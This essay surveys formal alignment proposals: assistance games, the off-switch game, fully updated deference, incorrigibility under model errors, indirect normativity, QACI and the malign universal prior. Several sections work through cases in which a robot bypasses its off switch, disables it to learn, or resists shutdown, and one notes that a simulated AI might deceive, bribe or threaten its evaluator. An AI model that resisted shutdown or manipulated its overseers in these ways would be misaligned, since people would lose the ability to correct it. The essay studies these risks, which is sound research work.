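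Real computers can do this only for tiny games. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work mostly used about ten possible values of θ or fewer, in small grids where the person wanted something like lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* uses an environment with about 10^400 possible values of θ, meant to make the goals more like those of real users. Just listing these values would take 10^300 times as many computations as Yudkowsky guessed a civilization could get out of this universe. A vast finite computer could still go through them one by one, but a practical method has to exploit the structure of the goals.

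The larger difficulty is that the solution assigns a policy to the person as well as to the robot, but designers can install only the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that finding the best pair of policies is not the same as solving the game in practice, because the players may fail to coordinate. A robot that expects the person to be teaching it will misread someone who is just making staples. The robot needs an accurate model of how its user behaves, along with the right Θ, the right reward function and reasonable starting probabilities, all of which are inputs to the computation.

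### The off-switch game

Supporters of assistance games hope that a robot unsure of what people want will let them stop it. Soares and others call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the simplest case. A robot is considering an action that would change a person's utility by U, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

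Suppose the robot gives the action a probability of 0.6 of being worth +10 and a probability of 0.4 of being worth −10. The person makes the wrong choice 20% of the time. The options are then worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- waiting: 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4

The robot waits, because the person usually prevents the harm. If the probability that the action is good is 0.95, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 10 = 7.5. The robot therefore bypasses the switch, because the person is more likely to stop a good action by mistake than to stop a bad one.

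| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting | Switching itself off | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −8 | −1 | 0 | Switch off |
| 0.60 | 2 | 4 | 0 | Wait |
| 0.80 | 6 | 6 | 0 | Act or wait |
| 0.95 | 9 | 7.5 | 0 | Act |

With these stakes, suppose the robot puts the probability at p and the person errs at a rate ε. Acting is then worth 10 × (2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10 × (p − ε), so waiting is best when p lies between ε and 1 − ε. The robot therefore defers when its confidence in either answer is lower than the person's chance of being right.

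Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result that if the person never errs, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. A robot that is already certain of U has a reason to wait only if the person makes no mistakes. As an example of justified disobedience, they say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

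The result depends on the robot treating the person's choice as information. If the robot expected to be switched off at random half of the time, waiting would be worth 1, half of the 2 it expects from acting, so it would act at once. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the robot uses a signal to estimate what the person wants. When the person has limited rationality, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

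Designers cannot make a robot as uncertain as possible about what a person wants, because it would be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot's value to its user peaks when its uncertainty matches the evidence. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the outcome as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's irrationality. A superintelligent robot would probably upset that balance, because it would gather evidence about what people want much faster than people became more reliable.

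#### When the robot can see what the person cannot

The theorem about a person who never errs also assumes that she knows the value of the action. Consider a robot that has inspected a boiler and knows whether it is sound or worn. The person sees only the pressure gauge, which the robot cannot see. All four combinations are equally likely, and starting the boiler is worth the following:

| | Gauge normal | Gauge high |
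|---|---|---|
| Boiler sound | +10 | +2 |
| Boiler worn | +6 | −10 |

If the robot always asks first, the person should allow the start when the gauge is normal and press the switch when it is high, because starting then yields either +2 or −10, which average −4. This plan is worth 4 on average. The robot would do better if it started a sound boiler without asking and asked only when the boiler is worn. That plan is worth 4.5, the most that anyone who knew all the facts could achieve. So a robot with the right goal may act without asking a perfectly rational person.

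If the robot could tell the person what it had found, always asking would also be worth 4.5. But a superintelligence may know far more than it can explain, and more computing power would widen this gap. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will obey shutdown requests under four conditions, including that the agent knows what the person observes and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. The boiler example violates both of these. There is a reason to keep the switch even for a robot that knows the person's utility function exactly. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the person may know some fact the robot doesn't that makes its plan disastrous.

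### Fully updated deference

In *Fully updated deference*, Yudkowsky objects that a robot with other ways to learn has a better option than waiting. In the example where the action is good with probability 0.6, suppose the robot can disable the switch, study people until it knows whether the action is good, and then decide. If studying them doesn't reduce the payoff, this plan is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 4 for waiting. If the study gave the right answer only 95% of the time, the plan would still be worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5.

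A robot that doesn't yet know the answer still has a reason to resist shutdown if it foresees that it will find out later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted this limitation. In their game, the person's decision about the switch is the only source of information about U, and they wrote that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with a robot that has gone badly wrong and considers only three hypotheses about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer screams and runs for the switch, which rules out blue. If the robot then picked one of the other two, or made half of each, it would expect to achieve half of what is possible. Letting the programmer take over would be better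 if people could achieve more than half on their own. If a million equally likely hypotheses were left instead of two, people would only need to achieve more than a millionth. But the robot can also ask which color people like, refuse to shut down, and then achieve nearly all of what is possible. Since people are less capable than the robot, this is better than letting them take over, however many hypotheses there are.

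An obvious repair is to prevent the robot from learning too much. *Fully updated deference* argues that this removes the reason to defer:

1. The robot defers because it expects people to act on the correct utility function. If so, their behavior reveals that function, and the robot can learn it by watching.
2. If people's behavior doesn't reveal the function, then what they do must be about equally good under all the functions that remain possible. A more capable robot can probably find something that is better under all of them.
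3. If no observation could ever settle the question, the robot will average over the remaining functions. It then behaves as if it had a single fixed utility function, and it resists shutdown like any other agent with a fixed goal.

The natural reply is that a robot certain of the right values doesn't need to defer. When the robot in the off-switch game acts at a probability of 0.95, the person gets 9 on average instead of 7.5. *Fully updated deference* accepts this, and says that if anyone could specify a set of utility functions and a link to evidence that reliably led to our true values, aligning a superintelligence would come down to building an agent with that specification. Its objection is that if an agent learned the wrong thing, its designers would want to stop it, and its uncertainty would not make it let them.

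Stuart Russell, a co-author of both 2016 papers, replied in an exchange published with the 2022 article that a robot could become certain that people want paperclips only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. He also questioned the step in which the robot keeps observing, because observing is an action that people might object to. Unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the robot should ask about that too. He added that if the robot's final utility function were 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of what was possible, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

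Yudkowsky replied that a robot stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule anyone can state today would settle on an average far from human values. According to the article, the disagreement depends on whether the robot could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing would correct.

Russell is right that the paperclip example assumes the error. His figure of 99.9% similarly assumes success, since it relies on a small error in the function causing only a small loss. But in an earlier remark that Soares quotes, Russell said that an optimizer will often set variables left out of its objective to extreme values, and that the result may be highly undesirable if people cared about one of them. A utility function could agree with ours on almost everything and still leave out something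 essential. The off-switch theorem doesn't protect people from this, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about their values are sound.

### Errors in the robot's model

The error can be as simple as a wrong sign. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyzes a robot that has a 10% chance of containing a programming mistake and doesn't consider that possibility. The robot must learn from a person the value of θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe action is always worth 1. A robot with the mistake calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54, so it always takes the risky action, even if it has learned θ correctly.

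In 5% of cases, θ = 1 and the faulty robot loses 50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The other cases can add at most 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.45, so the average payoff is at most −1.05. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because shutting down has a payoff of 0 and the robot calculates an expected payoff of at least 2 from carrying on.

Carey then considered a robot whose code forces it to obey the switch. The person can order the safe action and afterward order a shutdown. A sound robot takes the safe action and a faulty one shuts down, which is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works, the faulty one does so and the loss returns. Two patches also fail:

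- A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound robot shut down, and the game is then worth 0.
- Paying the robot, on shutdown, whatever it would otherwise have expected to earn removes its reason to avoid the switch only if avoiding it costs something. The loss returns if avoiding the switch brings a tiny gain, for instance because the robot can use the parts for something else.

The earlier theorems do not cover this robot because they assume that its beliefs about θ and the reward function are correct. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers have debated whether treating a shutdown command as evidence about values is a feature or a bug in such agents. It is a feature if the evidence leads the agent to the right conclusion. Carey argues that an off switch is for cases in which everything else has failed, including the agent's reasoning about evidence. *Core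 Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims that no agent maximizing a single stream of rewards can meet all of Soares's criteria for corrigibility in every setting with an off switch and a way to tamper with rewards. It proposes using several rewards in strict order of priority, with safety first.

Carey acknowledged that a robot uncertain about everything that could matter would be corrigible, but he considered the necessary calculations intractable. Unlimited computing power removes that obstacle. A designer with a hypercomputer could have the robot consider every computable reward function, including the one with the wrong sign, and every computable way a person might act on each. The robot would then have to learn from people which combination was right.

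### Why behavior does not reveal values

Most programs that infer what people want assume that people usually choose what they prefer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the standard formula, known as Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person makes choice c is proportional to

exp(β × U(c)),

where U(c) is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best option.

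Suppose a person chooses tea over coffee 88% of the time. The formula fits if tea is worth 1 more than coffee to her and β is 2. It fits equally well if tea is worth 1 less and β is −2, because the two minus signs cancel. In the second case, she prefers coffee but usually chooses tea. Researchers exclude this case by requiring β to be positive, which is a sensible assumption but isn't learned from her choices.

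Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann turned this observation into a general result in 2018. They split an explanation of behavior into a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions. Take a person whose behavior is a complete rule B that specifies what she does in every situation. At least three explanations fit it perfectly:

- She is rational, and her reward is 1 whenever she does what B specifies and 0 otherwise.
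- She is anti-rational, meaning that she does whatever minimizes her reward, and her reward is the negative of the first one.
- She has no reward at all and simply follows B.

These explanations predict the same behavior in every possible situation, so neither further observation nor a perfect simulation of her behavior could separate them. The choice among them matters a great deal for a robot meant to serve her, because the first two imply opposite actions and the third gives no reason to prefer any action. If the robot gave the first two equal probability, they would cancel out and every action would have an expected utility of 0.

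A universal prior favors the simplest explanation, but this doesn't solve the problem, as a count of program lengths shows. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for B.

1. Each of the three explanations consists of that program and a few added instructions, such as "maximize agreement with this". Each is therefore only slightly longer than K bits.
2. The correct explanation, whatever it is, must also produce B when its planner acts on its reward. Anyone who had it could therefore generate B, so it cannot be much shorter than K bits.
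3. The correct explanation can thus beat the other three by at most a small, fixed number of bits. It will lose if it contains information that B doesn't, such as which of her actions were mistakes.

If marking the mistakes took 1,000 extra bits, the prior probability of the correct explanation would be lower by a factor of about 2^1000. This is a stronger obstacle than a lack of data or computing power, because the robot in this argument has unlimited amounts of both.

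### Which extra assumptions would be enough

The result still allows for assumptions that don't come from behavior, and people rely on them all the time. When a friend loses a game of chess, we assume she wanted to win and overlooked one of her opponent's replies, rather than that she wanted to lose. We assume this because we know she can look only a few moves ahead.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend models of this kind, which they call resource-rational. Such a model assumes that a person makes good use of limited time and thought. It excludes the anti-rational explanation and accounts for many errors without treating them as desires. It is also better than a model that treats errors as random slips, because human errors follow patterns. For example, people misjudge very high and very low probabilities, and change their choices when someone describes the same options differently. A robot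 using the random-slip model would mistake these patterns for preferences.

A designer could also list the known biases, but any bias missing from the list would distort what the robot learned. The robot could instead learn the biases together with the values, but that brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem unless something limits what can count as a bias.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) suggests that a robot that knew some of a person's values could use the connections among them to predict others, including in new situations. People value many things for what they lead to. If the robot knew that she wanted to stay healthy, it could infer that she would value a new vaccine, even if it had never seen her choose one. But the robot would need to have some of her values right to begin with.

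The argument from behavior also doesn't cover what happens inside the brain. A person who calculates what she wants and a person who follows a giant list of instructions could behave identically while their brains worked differently. A robot with a detailed model of a brain could tell them apart. Soares describes a design of this kind. The designers have to find the operator in the robot's world model, mark that part as the model of the operator, and write explicit rules for extracting preferences from it. Those rules would have to state which brain activity counts as wanting something, and neither the brain nor the behavior determines that.

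So a designer has to supply at least one assumption about how values relate to people. Russell thinks critics underrate the progress made by reducing the problem to this. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he compared it to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Someone who cannot write down the answer has still made real progress if they can write an algorithm that finds it and prove the algorithm correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. But he said that nobody knows such a rule, and that any version stated in English would be either too vague to mean anything or deadly. The analogy also assumes that we can check the algorithm. We can define a square root exactly and test an answer by multiplication, but we have no independent definition of a person's values to check the robot's answer against.

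### Objections to preferences as the target

Some people may not have a utility function for the robot to find. Suppose that someone cannot decide between a career in law and one in music, and that a slightly higher salary in law would leave her still undecided. If the two careers had equal utility for her, any raise in law would make her prefer it, and if their utilities differed, she would already prefer one of them. She may lack a complete ranking because the two lives are good in ways that she cannot measure on one scale. Every θ in an assistance game assigns a definite reward to every outcome, so none of them describes her, and the robot starts with a misspecified model like the one that Carey warned about.

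Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make several objections of this kind. People often construct a preference when they have to choose, basing it on reasons and values that matter more to them than the preference does. Preferences also change over time and differ between contexts. An assistance game defines θ as constant, so it gives no guidance to a robot that could persuade someone to want something else. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* adds everyday cases in which observed choices are a poor guide to what a person wants. Its author had spent the day writing and deleting drafts, though that was not what he most wanted from life. On his worst days, he had also wished that the world didn't exist.

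Defenders of assistance games can answer some of these objections by letting the reward depend on whole histories, allowing incomplete rankings, or aiming at what a person would want after reflection. Each change makes the model more realistic but requires the designer to specify more. For example, a robot that serves someone with an incomplete ranking needs a rule for choosing between outcomes that she cannot compare.

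A further problem arises when a robot has to learn from several people whose interests conflict. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that impossibility theorems about voting apply in this case. Suppose a robot maximizes the total benefit to Ann, who would gain 1 from plan X, and Ben, who would gain 3 from plan Y. The robot would choose Y, but Ann could get X by making it believe that X is worth 10 to her. Fickinger and colleagues study a game in which people must show their preferences by making real choices before the robot acts. To mislead the robot, Ann would have to choose things she likes less, and they explore how far this reduces the incentive to mislead. A robot that could read her values directly would not be fooled, but it would still need a way to compare her gains with Ben's.

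Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target. They want AI systems to follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a good assistant, and they want the people affected to negotiate those standards. Their proposal is meant for many systems, each with its own role, and fits them better than it fits a single agent with unlimited power. Someone would have to write that agent's standard precisely enough for a program to use.

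## Values defined by what people would conclude after long reflection

A designer could define a machine's goal as whatever a person would conclude if she thought for long enough under good conditions. The machine would not have to infer her values from her behavior, because she would work out for herself which of her actions were mistakes. Her final answer would be right by definition. Nick Bostrom named this approach indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

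Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea as a utility function over possible worlds w:

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealized process of reflection

Defining values as what people would conclude after long reflection leaves those conclusions unspecified. To turn the definition into a specification, a designer has to say who reflects, for how long, with what help, and how the machine obtains the answer.

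### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known informal version is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that an AI should do what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we wish we were. In his simplest example, Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He asks for box A only because he thinks it holds the diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred will give him box B.

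Most cases are harder because greater knowledge would change what people want as well as how they try to get it. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to track how unpredictable each extrapolation was, how much it contradicted itself, and how hard the result would be for the person to understand today. "Coherent" refers to agreement between people. The AI would act where their extrapolated wishes reinforced one another and hold back where they conflicted.

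Nobody could write this definition as a program. The essay doesn't specify which facts people would learn or in what order, and someone who studied neuroscience before theology might reach different conclusions from someone who studied theology first. The essay also gives no formula for measuring agreement among billions of people.

### Christiano's definition

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, replaced the idealized process with a mathematical definition. It has five steps.

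1. **Record a person.** Researchers collect detailed brain scans of a volunteer, along with what she saw and heard at the time. The recording becomes a long string of digits inside the definition.
2. **Define her mathematically.** Among all the programs that reproduce the recording, pick out the simplest, using the universal prior. Call it H. Nobody has to understand how her brain works.
3. **Define her surroundings.** Call these T. They include a terminal connected to an imaginary computer that runs any program instantly, however many steps it takes. A standard programming language with unlimited memory is enough to define it.
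4. **Let H and T interact.** She can use the computer to make herself comfortable, create colleagues by simulating other people, and build up a research community that works for as long as it likes.
5. **Read off the result.** When she has finished, she enters a number between 0 and 1. That number is U, and the AI's goal is to make it as high as possible.

The AI's choices can matter even though the definition already fixes U, the number it maximizes, because the deliberators can simulate the Earth with the AI on it, see how it behaves, and enter a high number only if they approve. The real AI and the simulated one run the same program, so they act the same way. The AI therefore needs a decision theory that accounts for this connection. If it counted only the physical effects of its actions, it would find no way to influence U. In a variant, the deliberators output a utility function, which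 the AI applies to outcomes in our world. They would not have to simulate the AI, but the designers would have to settle in advance what form a utility function takes and how the AI connects it to the world.

The second step needs a hypercomputer, since no ordinary program can find the shortest program that fits a recording. Limiting the length and running time of the candidate programs would let a vast finite computer finish the search. The fourth step is harder to limit. If the volunteer accidentally starts a program that never stops, she never enters a number and U is undefined. A safety mechanism could interrupt any program after a million years, but she would eventually want to run longer ones, so no fixed limit is satisfactory.

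Christiano expected a real AI to reason about U, much as we can, rather than carry out this computation. We don't know exactly what the volunteer would conclude, but we can be fairly confident that she would disapprove of an AI that tortured people.

Christiano concluded that the definition does not adequately solve the problem of controlling AI. But unlike AIXI's reward, it meets the standard he called "not terrible", meaning that it does not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursues it without further restrictions. To his knowledge, it was the first precise goal to meet that standard.

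### Who else fits the recording

The most studied weakness is in the second step. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, lists four kinds of program that could predict what a person types next:

- one that simulates her and her immediate surroundings;
- one that simulates the whole Earth and finds her on it;
- one that simulates the universe from its beginning and finds her in it;
- one that simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and output what she types.

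The universal prior ignores how long a program takes to run, and the laws and initial state of a universe may take far fewer bits to describe than a brain does, so the third kind of program may well be simpler than the first two. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already noted that the best specification of a human might consist mostly of a description of the universe, which would tell us nothing about the human alone. He also considered the danger in the fourth kind, that a more powerful agent might be simulating the person and could control the result.

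He developed this second problem in a 2016 post about what the universal prior would contain, and researchers now call it the malign prior argument. It applies to the definition of a person as follows.

1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves. Xu estimates that about 16 bytes might be enough, using the Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules), a starting pattern, and a rule for reading off one of the cells as output.
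2. The inhabitants spread through their universe and discover its laws. They realize that a simple program could be producing their world, and that what they do to certain parts of it may count as that program's output.
3. They also realize that someone in another universe may use the universal prior to make an important decision. They simulate such universes, find the volunteer, and arrange for their output to match her recording exactly.
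4. The recording ends. Their output now stands for what "she" does in the hypothetical room, and they can choose it. They have her enter numbers that reward the AI for serving their goals.

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then changes its behavior need not be longer than one that simply predicts correctly. The change follows from the inhabitants' plans, which need no extra code because they arise when the program simulates the inhabitants' universe.

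The limit on how many mistakes the universal prior makes does not protect against this. Every program that fits the recording has predicted it without a mistake, and nobody ever checks its predictions of what the volunteer does in the hypothetical room. The inhabitants need to deceive the AI only once, about the answer that determines its goal.

#### How the two programs compare

The argument depends on a comparison of program lengths. Suppose it takes c bits to specify the inhabitants' universe and the part of it that serves as output. The intended program, which describes our universe and the location of the recording, doesn't pay this cost. But the inhabitants have an advantage in return. Most of the places that a program could point to are in empty space or inside stars, and they can ignore all of these. They consider only places where someone is about to use the prior for an important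 decision. If such places hold a fraction 2^(−s) of the total weight, ignoring the rest makes the inhabitants' predictions of our recording 2^s times more probable. The odds in favor of their program are then

2^(s − c) to 1.

Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that suits the inhabitants, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to interest them. These guesses make s about 30 to 40. If c is 128 bits, or 16 bytes, the intended program wins by a factor of at least 2^88. But the guesses leave out how few locations contain anyone who uses the prior at all, which could make s much larger. Xu also estimates that the observations showing that we are in such a situation would contain at least a megabyte of information, which is far more than 16 bytes. However, a megabyte is the length of the evidence, and the comparison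 depends on how rare the situation is. Nobody has a reliable estimate of s, so the argument identifies a real possibility without showing that the inhabitants would win.

### Replies to the malign prior argument

One reply is that the inhabitants cannot know which part of their world is the output. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* imagines that they have worked out everything about the machine that runs their universe except its output rules. If the machine has 80 instructions and each could write a 0, a 1 or nothing, there are 3^80 possible sets of output rules, or about 10^38. Nothing they observe favors any of these, so intelligence cannot help them guess better than chance.

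Christiano replied in the same discussion that the intended program has a similar problem. None of those simple rules would read the data from a particular camera on Earth. A rule that did would need a lot of extra machinery, and he expects far more of the rules with such machinery to read something that an advanced civilization could control, such as the most energetic events in its universe. The civilization could also try many channels at once. His reply rebuts the claim of impossibility, because the inhabitants only have to do better than a camera that nobody built for the purpose, but it still depends on his intuition about which output rules are common.

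Another difficulty is that no ordinary program can compute the universal prior. nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, points out that the inhabitants live inside an ordinary program, so they cannot simulate anyone who uses the prior. They can simulate people who use a practical approximation, but such a method would favor fast programs, and a program that has to simulate an entire universe first is extremely slow. So the inhabitants could influence the true prior but wouldn't understand it well enough to benefit, and they couldn't influence a practical method that they did understand. A commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require a complete simulation. An expert on a government panel can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government.

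The difficulty is also less serious for Christiano's definition of a person than for an AI that makes all its predictions with the universal prior. The people who write the definition refer to the prior but do not compute it. The inhabitants may be able to simulate these people's universe, and they could reason about the definition as we do.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025), a former skeptic, partly changes his mind. He now accepts that the universal prior doesn't assume its data come from a predictor inside the world, so it gives a low probability to their coming from a robot's sensors rather than, say, a dust cloud. That probability is higher under the hypothesis of another universe whose inhabitants look for predictors. But Wyeth lists many conditions that the other universe would have to meet. It must be simple, and it must produce intelligent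 life fairly early, because specifying a very late time might take too many bits. Its inhabitants must have a great deal of computing power, care about influencing other universes, and perhaps coordinate with rivals who have the same idea. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. His post is the newest entry in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, a list last edited in February 2026.

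In *"The Solomonoff prior is malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) removes most of the technical apparatus. Suppose people ask an honest, superintelligent oracle whether they will be glad in ten years that they fought a war. The oracle reasons that simulations of such moments take little computing power and probably outnumber real ones. It expects the simulators to reward the answer they prefer, so it predicts that the people will be glad if they surrender. Matolcsi argues that instead of asking for a probability, the people should weight each possibility by how much their decision would affect if it were true, because a decision in the real world affects far more than the same decision in a short simulation.

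This is good advice for an agent that already has values. It is hard to apply to Christiano's second step, because judging how much depends on a possibility requires values, and those are supposed to come from the volunteer's reflections.

Researchers have also looked for a safer prior, for example by penalizing programs that take a long time to run. This would count against a universe that simulates ours. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* doubts that this would work, because a hypothesis need not simulate the surrounding universe in full. It could instead consist of brief, abstract reasoning about what simulators would want. Another approach, infra-Bayesian physicalism, uses hypotheses that describe the world without singling out one observer's data. The intended hypothesis then no longer has a complexity penalty for specifying where a recording is located,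 so the inhabitants of a simulating universe lose much of their advantage.

The argument is strongest when applied to a definition like Christiano's, which uses the universal prior itself and relies entirely on one answer that nobody can check. Several people who take the argument seriously, including Matolcsi, doubt that it matters for AI systems that anyone will build soon.

### Objections to the deliberation

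Even if the second step succeeds and H really is the volunteer, an AI aiming for a high number might still try to influence her. If she studies the AI by running a copy of it, the copy could try to deceive, bribe or threaten her. The usual answer is that she should treat the AI like any other dangerous program and not run it until she knows how to do so safely. This is easier if she outputs a utility function, because then she never has to run the AI. To grade its behavior with a number, she has to examine it at some point.

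A commenter on *An argument against indirect normativity*, who appears to be Yudkowsky, agreed that a distant agent could take control of an AI by blackmail if its designers had not prepared for this. He added that nobody yet knew how to describe an agent immune to blackmail, and that the danger was not specific to indirect normativity.

Another objection is that a precise definition may be useless to the AI. The definition could replace the recording with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to compute from the recording but practically impossible to reverse, and an instruction to search for the recording that matches it. This would still specify the same person and the same U. We would still expect her to disapprove of torture, but an AI that had only the definition could not work this out. So the AI may be unable to draw conclusions about U even when people can. Christiano suggested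 that the AI could notice that humans are good at predicting other humans, and then borrow their methods or ask them. His critic replied that the AI would already need a usable model of a human to do this.

Unlimited computing power removes part of this objection. A vast but finite computer could reverse the hash by trying every possible recording. But it might not be able to finish the deliberation, because the volunteer's imaginary computer has no limit, so she could run a program too large for the AI's machine. The AI would then have to act on its best guess about U, perhaps permanently.

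The volunteer may also be a poor judge by the time she answers. A person shut in a room for a hundred years with one moral question might become ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that she would create a pleasant environment and a community early on. But she has to do this alone, and her early choices affect everything after them. She might accidentally alter her own values, or make the room so enjoyable that she never finishes. Once she realized she was hypothetical, she might also decide that hypothetical people matter as much as real ones, and direct the AI to serve the people in her simulation instead of those outside it.

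Different volunteers would probably give different answers, as might the same volunteer if she read different books in her first year. Christiano's definition avoids this ambiguity by choosing one person and one room, but that choice is arbitrary. Coherent extrapolated volition includes everyone but doesn't specify how to combine their conclusions. Critics of idealized reflection suspect that no version of it has special authority. To choose between two ways of idealizing a person, we need a view about which is better, but the idealization was supposed to tell us what is better.

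Some readers objected that the scheme avoids the hardest questions of ethics and decision theory by assigning them to hypothetical people with hypothetical computers, when researchers could be studying those questions now. Defenders answered that nobody has to upload a brain, because the definition only tells the AI what to aim at. They also argued that people who face a possible catastrophe are right to leave the philosophy to someone with more time. Delegation is not a defect in itself, but our only evidence for the volunteer's answer would be our confidence in her and in the room.

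### A chain of ordinary people

Christiano returned to the idea in the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge that he wrote with Cotra and Xu. This version replaces the solitary volunteer with a chain of people living in fairly normal conditions. Someone today considers several ways the next short period might go and chooses the future person whose judgment she would most trust. That person makes a similar choice, and so on, until someone far along the chain evaluates the AI's plan.

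This answers several of the objections. Nobody spends a century alone or has to build a society from nothing. Each person is only slightly removed from the one who chose her, so someone who still has good judgment has a chance to reject a future in which people are going mad. The evaluators also don't have to live in the future the AI's plan would produce, so the AI gains nothing by planning to manipulate the people in that future. A learned model of the world predicts the people, so there is no need to search for the shortest program that fits a brain scan.

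This approach works only if the reporter is truthful. If the reporter is a human simulator, people may choose successors who only appear to be safe and sane. Small changes along the chain of successors could also add up to a result that the first person would reject. People with different starting points may still disagree at the end.

### QACI, a question sent into the past

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, avoids defining a person. Leake founded Orthogonal, a research organization that published a two-part plan in 2023. The first part is a formal goal that would lead to good worlds if pursued, and QACI is Orthogonal's best candidate for it. The second is an AI that accepts any formal goal and chooses actions that achieve it. Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* sets out the mathematics for the first part, and Leake's *an Evangelion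 dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* explains the reasoning behind it.

The procedure starts with something that a researcher can actually do.

1. **Question.** She generates a large file of random data and stores it on a computer.
2. **Answer.** After a fixed interval, say a week, she saves a second file on the same computer.
3. **Location.** The formal goal considers possible descriptions of the universe, with more weight on the simpler ones, and finds both files in each.
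4. **Counterfactual replacement.** It replaces the random data with a real question, leaves the rest of the world as it was, and works out what would have happened over the following week. Whatever the second file would then have contained is the answer.

The result is a function A that maps any question q to the answer A(q) that the researcher would have given. She never has to actually receive the question, as long as she is someone who would realize what was happening and do her best to reply if she opened the file and found a message there.

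A week is too short to settle the nature of human values, so Leake's scheme repeats the process. The researcher can write down her progress and pass it on as the next question, which gives A(A(q)), then A(A(A(q))), and so on. A million repetitions would amount to about 19,000 years of work, although nobody would experience more than one week. Every repetition starts with the same person in the same state of mind, so she cannot go mad from isolation, but errors can still build up in her notes. She could also design a better process and pass control to that, or consult other runs of herself, which would make the scheme resemble HCH. Eventually an answer contains a utility function written in a formal language, and the AI maximizes its expected value. Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* groups some of the work under a heading that describes QACI as an implementation of long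 reflection and coherent extrapolated volition.

#### Finding a file in a universe

A file is easier to specify precisely than a person, because the designers know every bit of it. But the description of the universe may be in terms of quantum fields, with no mention of the device that stores the file as a pattern of magnetism or electric charge. The goal therefore needs a general rule for when a piece of the world contains a given string of bits. Orthogonal calls this the blob location problem.

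A rule that allowed any method of decoding would find the file everywhere, since a contrived method could read it from a rock. But such a method has to contain the file itself, and if the file is random data, which can't be compressed, the method must be about as long as the file. If the file is a million bits long and it takes 10,000 bits to describe where it really is and how the computer stores it, a preference for simple methods favors the real location by a factor of about 2^990,000.

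The replacement is harder to define. The computer may hold several copies of the file, in memory, on a disk and in a backup. If the goal changes only one copy, the researcher may see the old data or an error message. If it changes all of them, it needs a rule for what counts as a copy and whether to change her memory of having seen the original. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* uses a "carver", a function that splits the world into the file and everything else, and supplies a way to put a different file back. According to the sketch, the carver would return garbage in the vast majority of other worlds. The hope is that it would work often enough for the genuine answers to outweigh the garbage.

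That hope is reasonable if the errors are random, but the malign prior argument gives a reason to think they might not be, because QACI also relies on a preference for simple descriptions of the universe. A civilization elsewhere could create its own copy of the interval, with the right random file at the start and answers it chose at the end. An accidental match with the file is practically impossible because its data are random, but a civilization that can simulate our universe could read the file and copy it.

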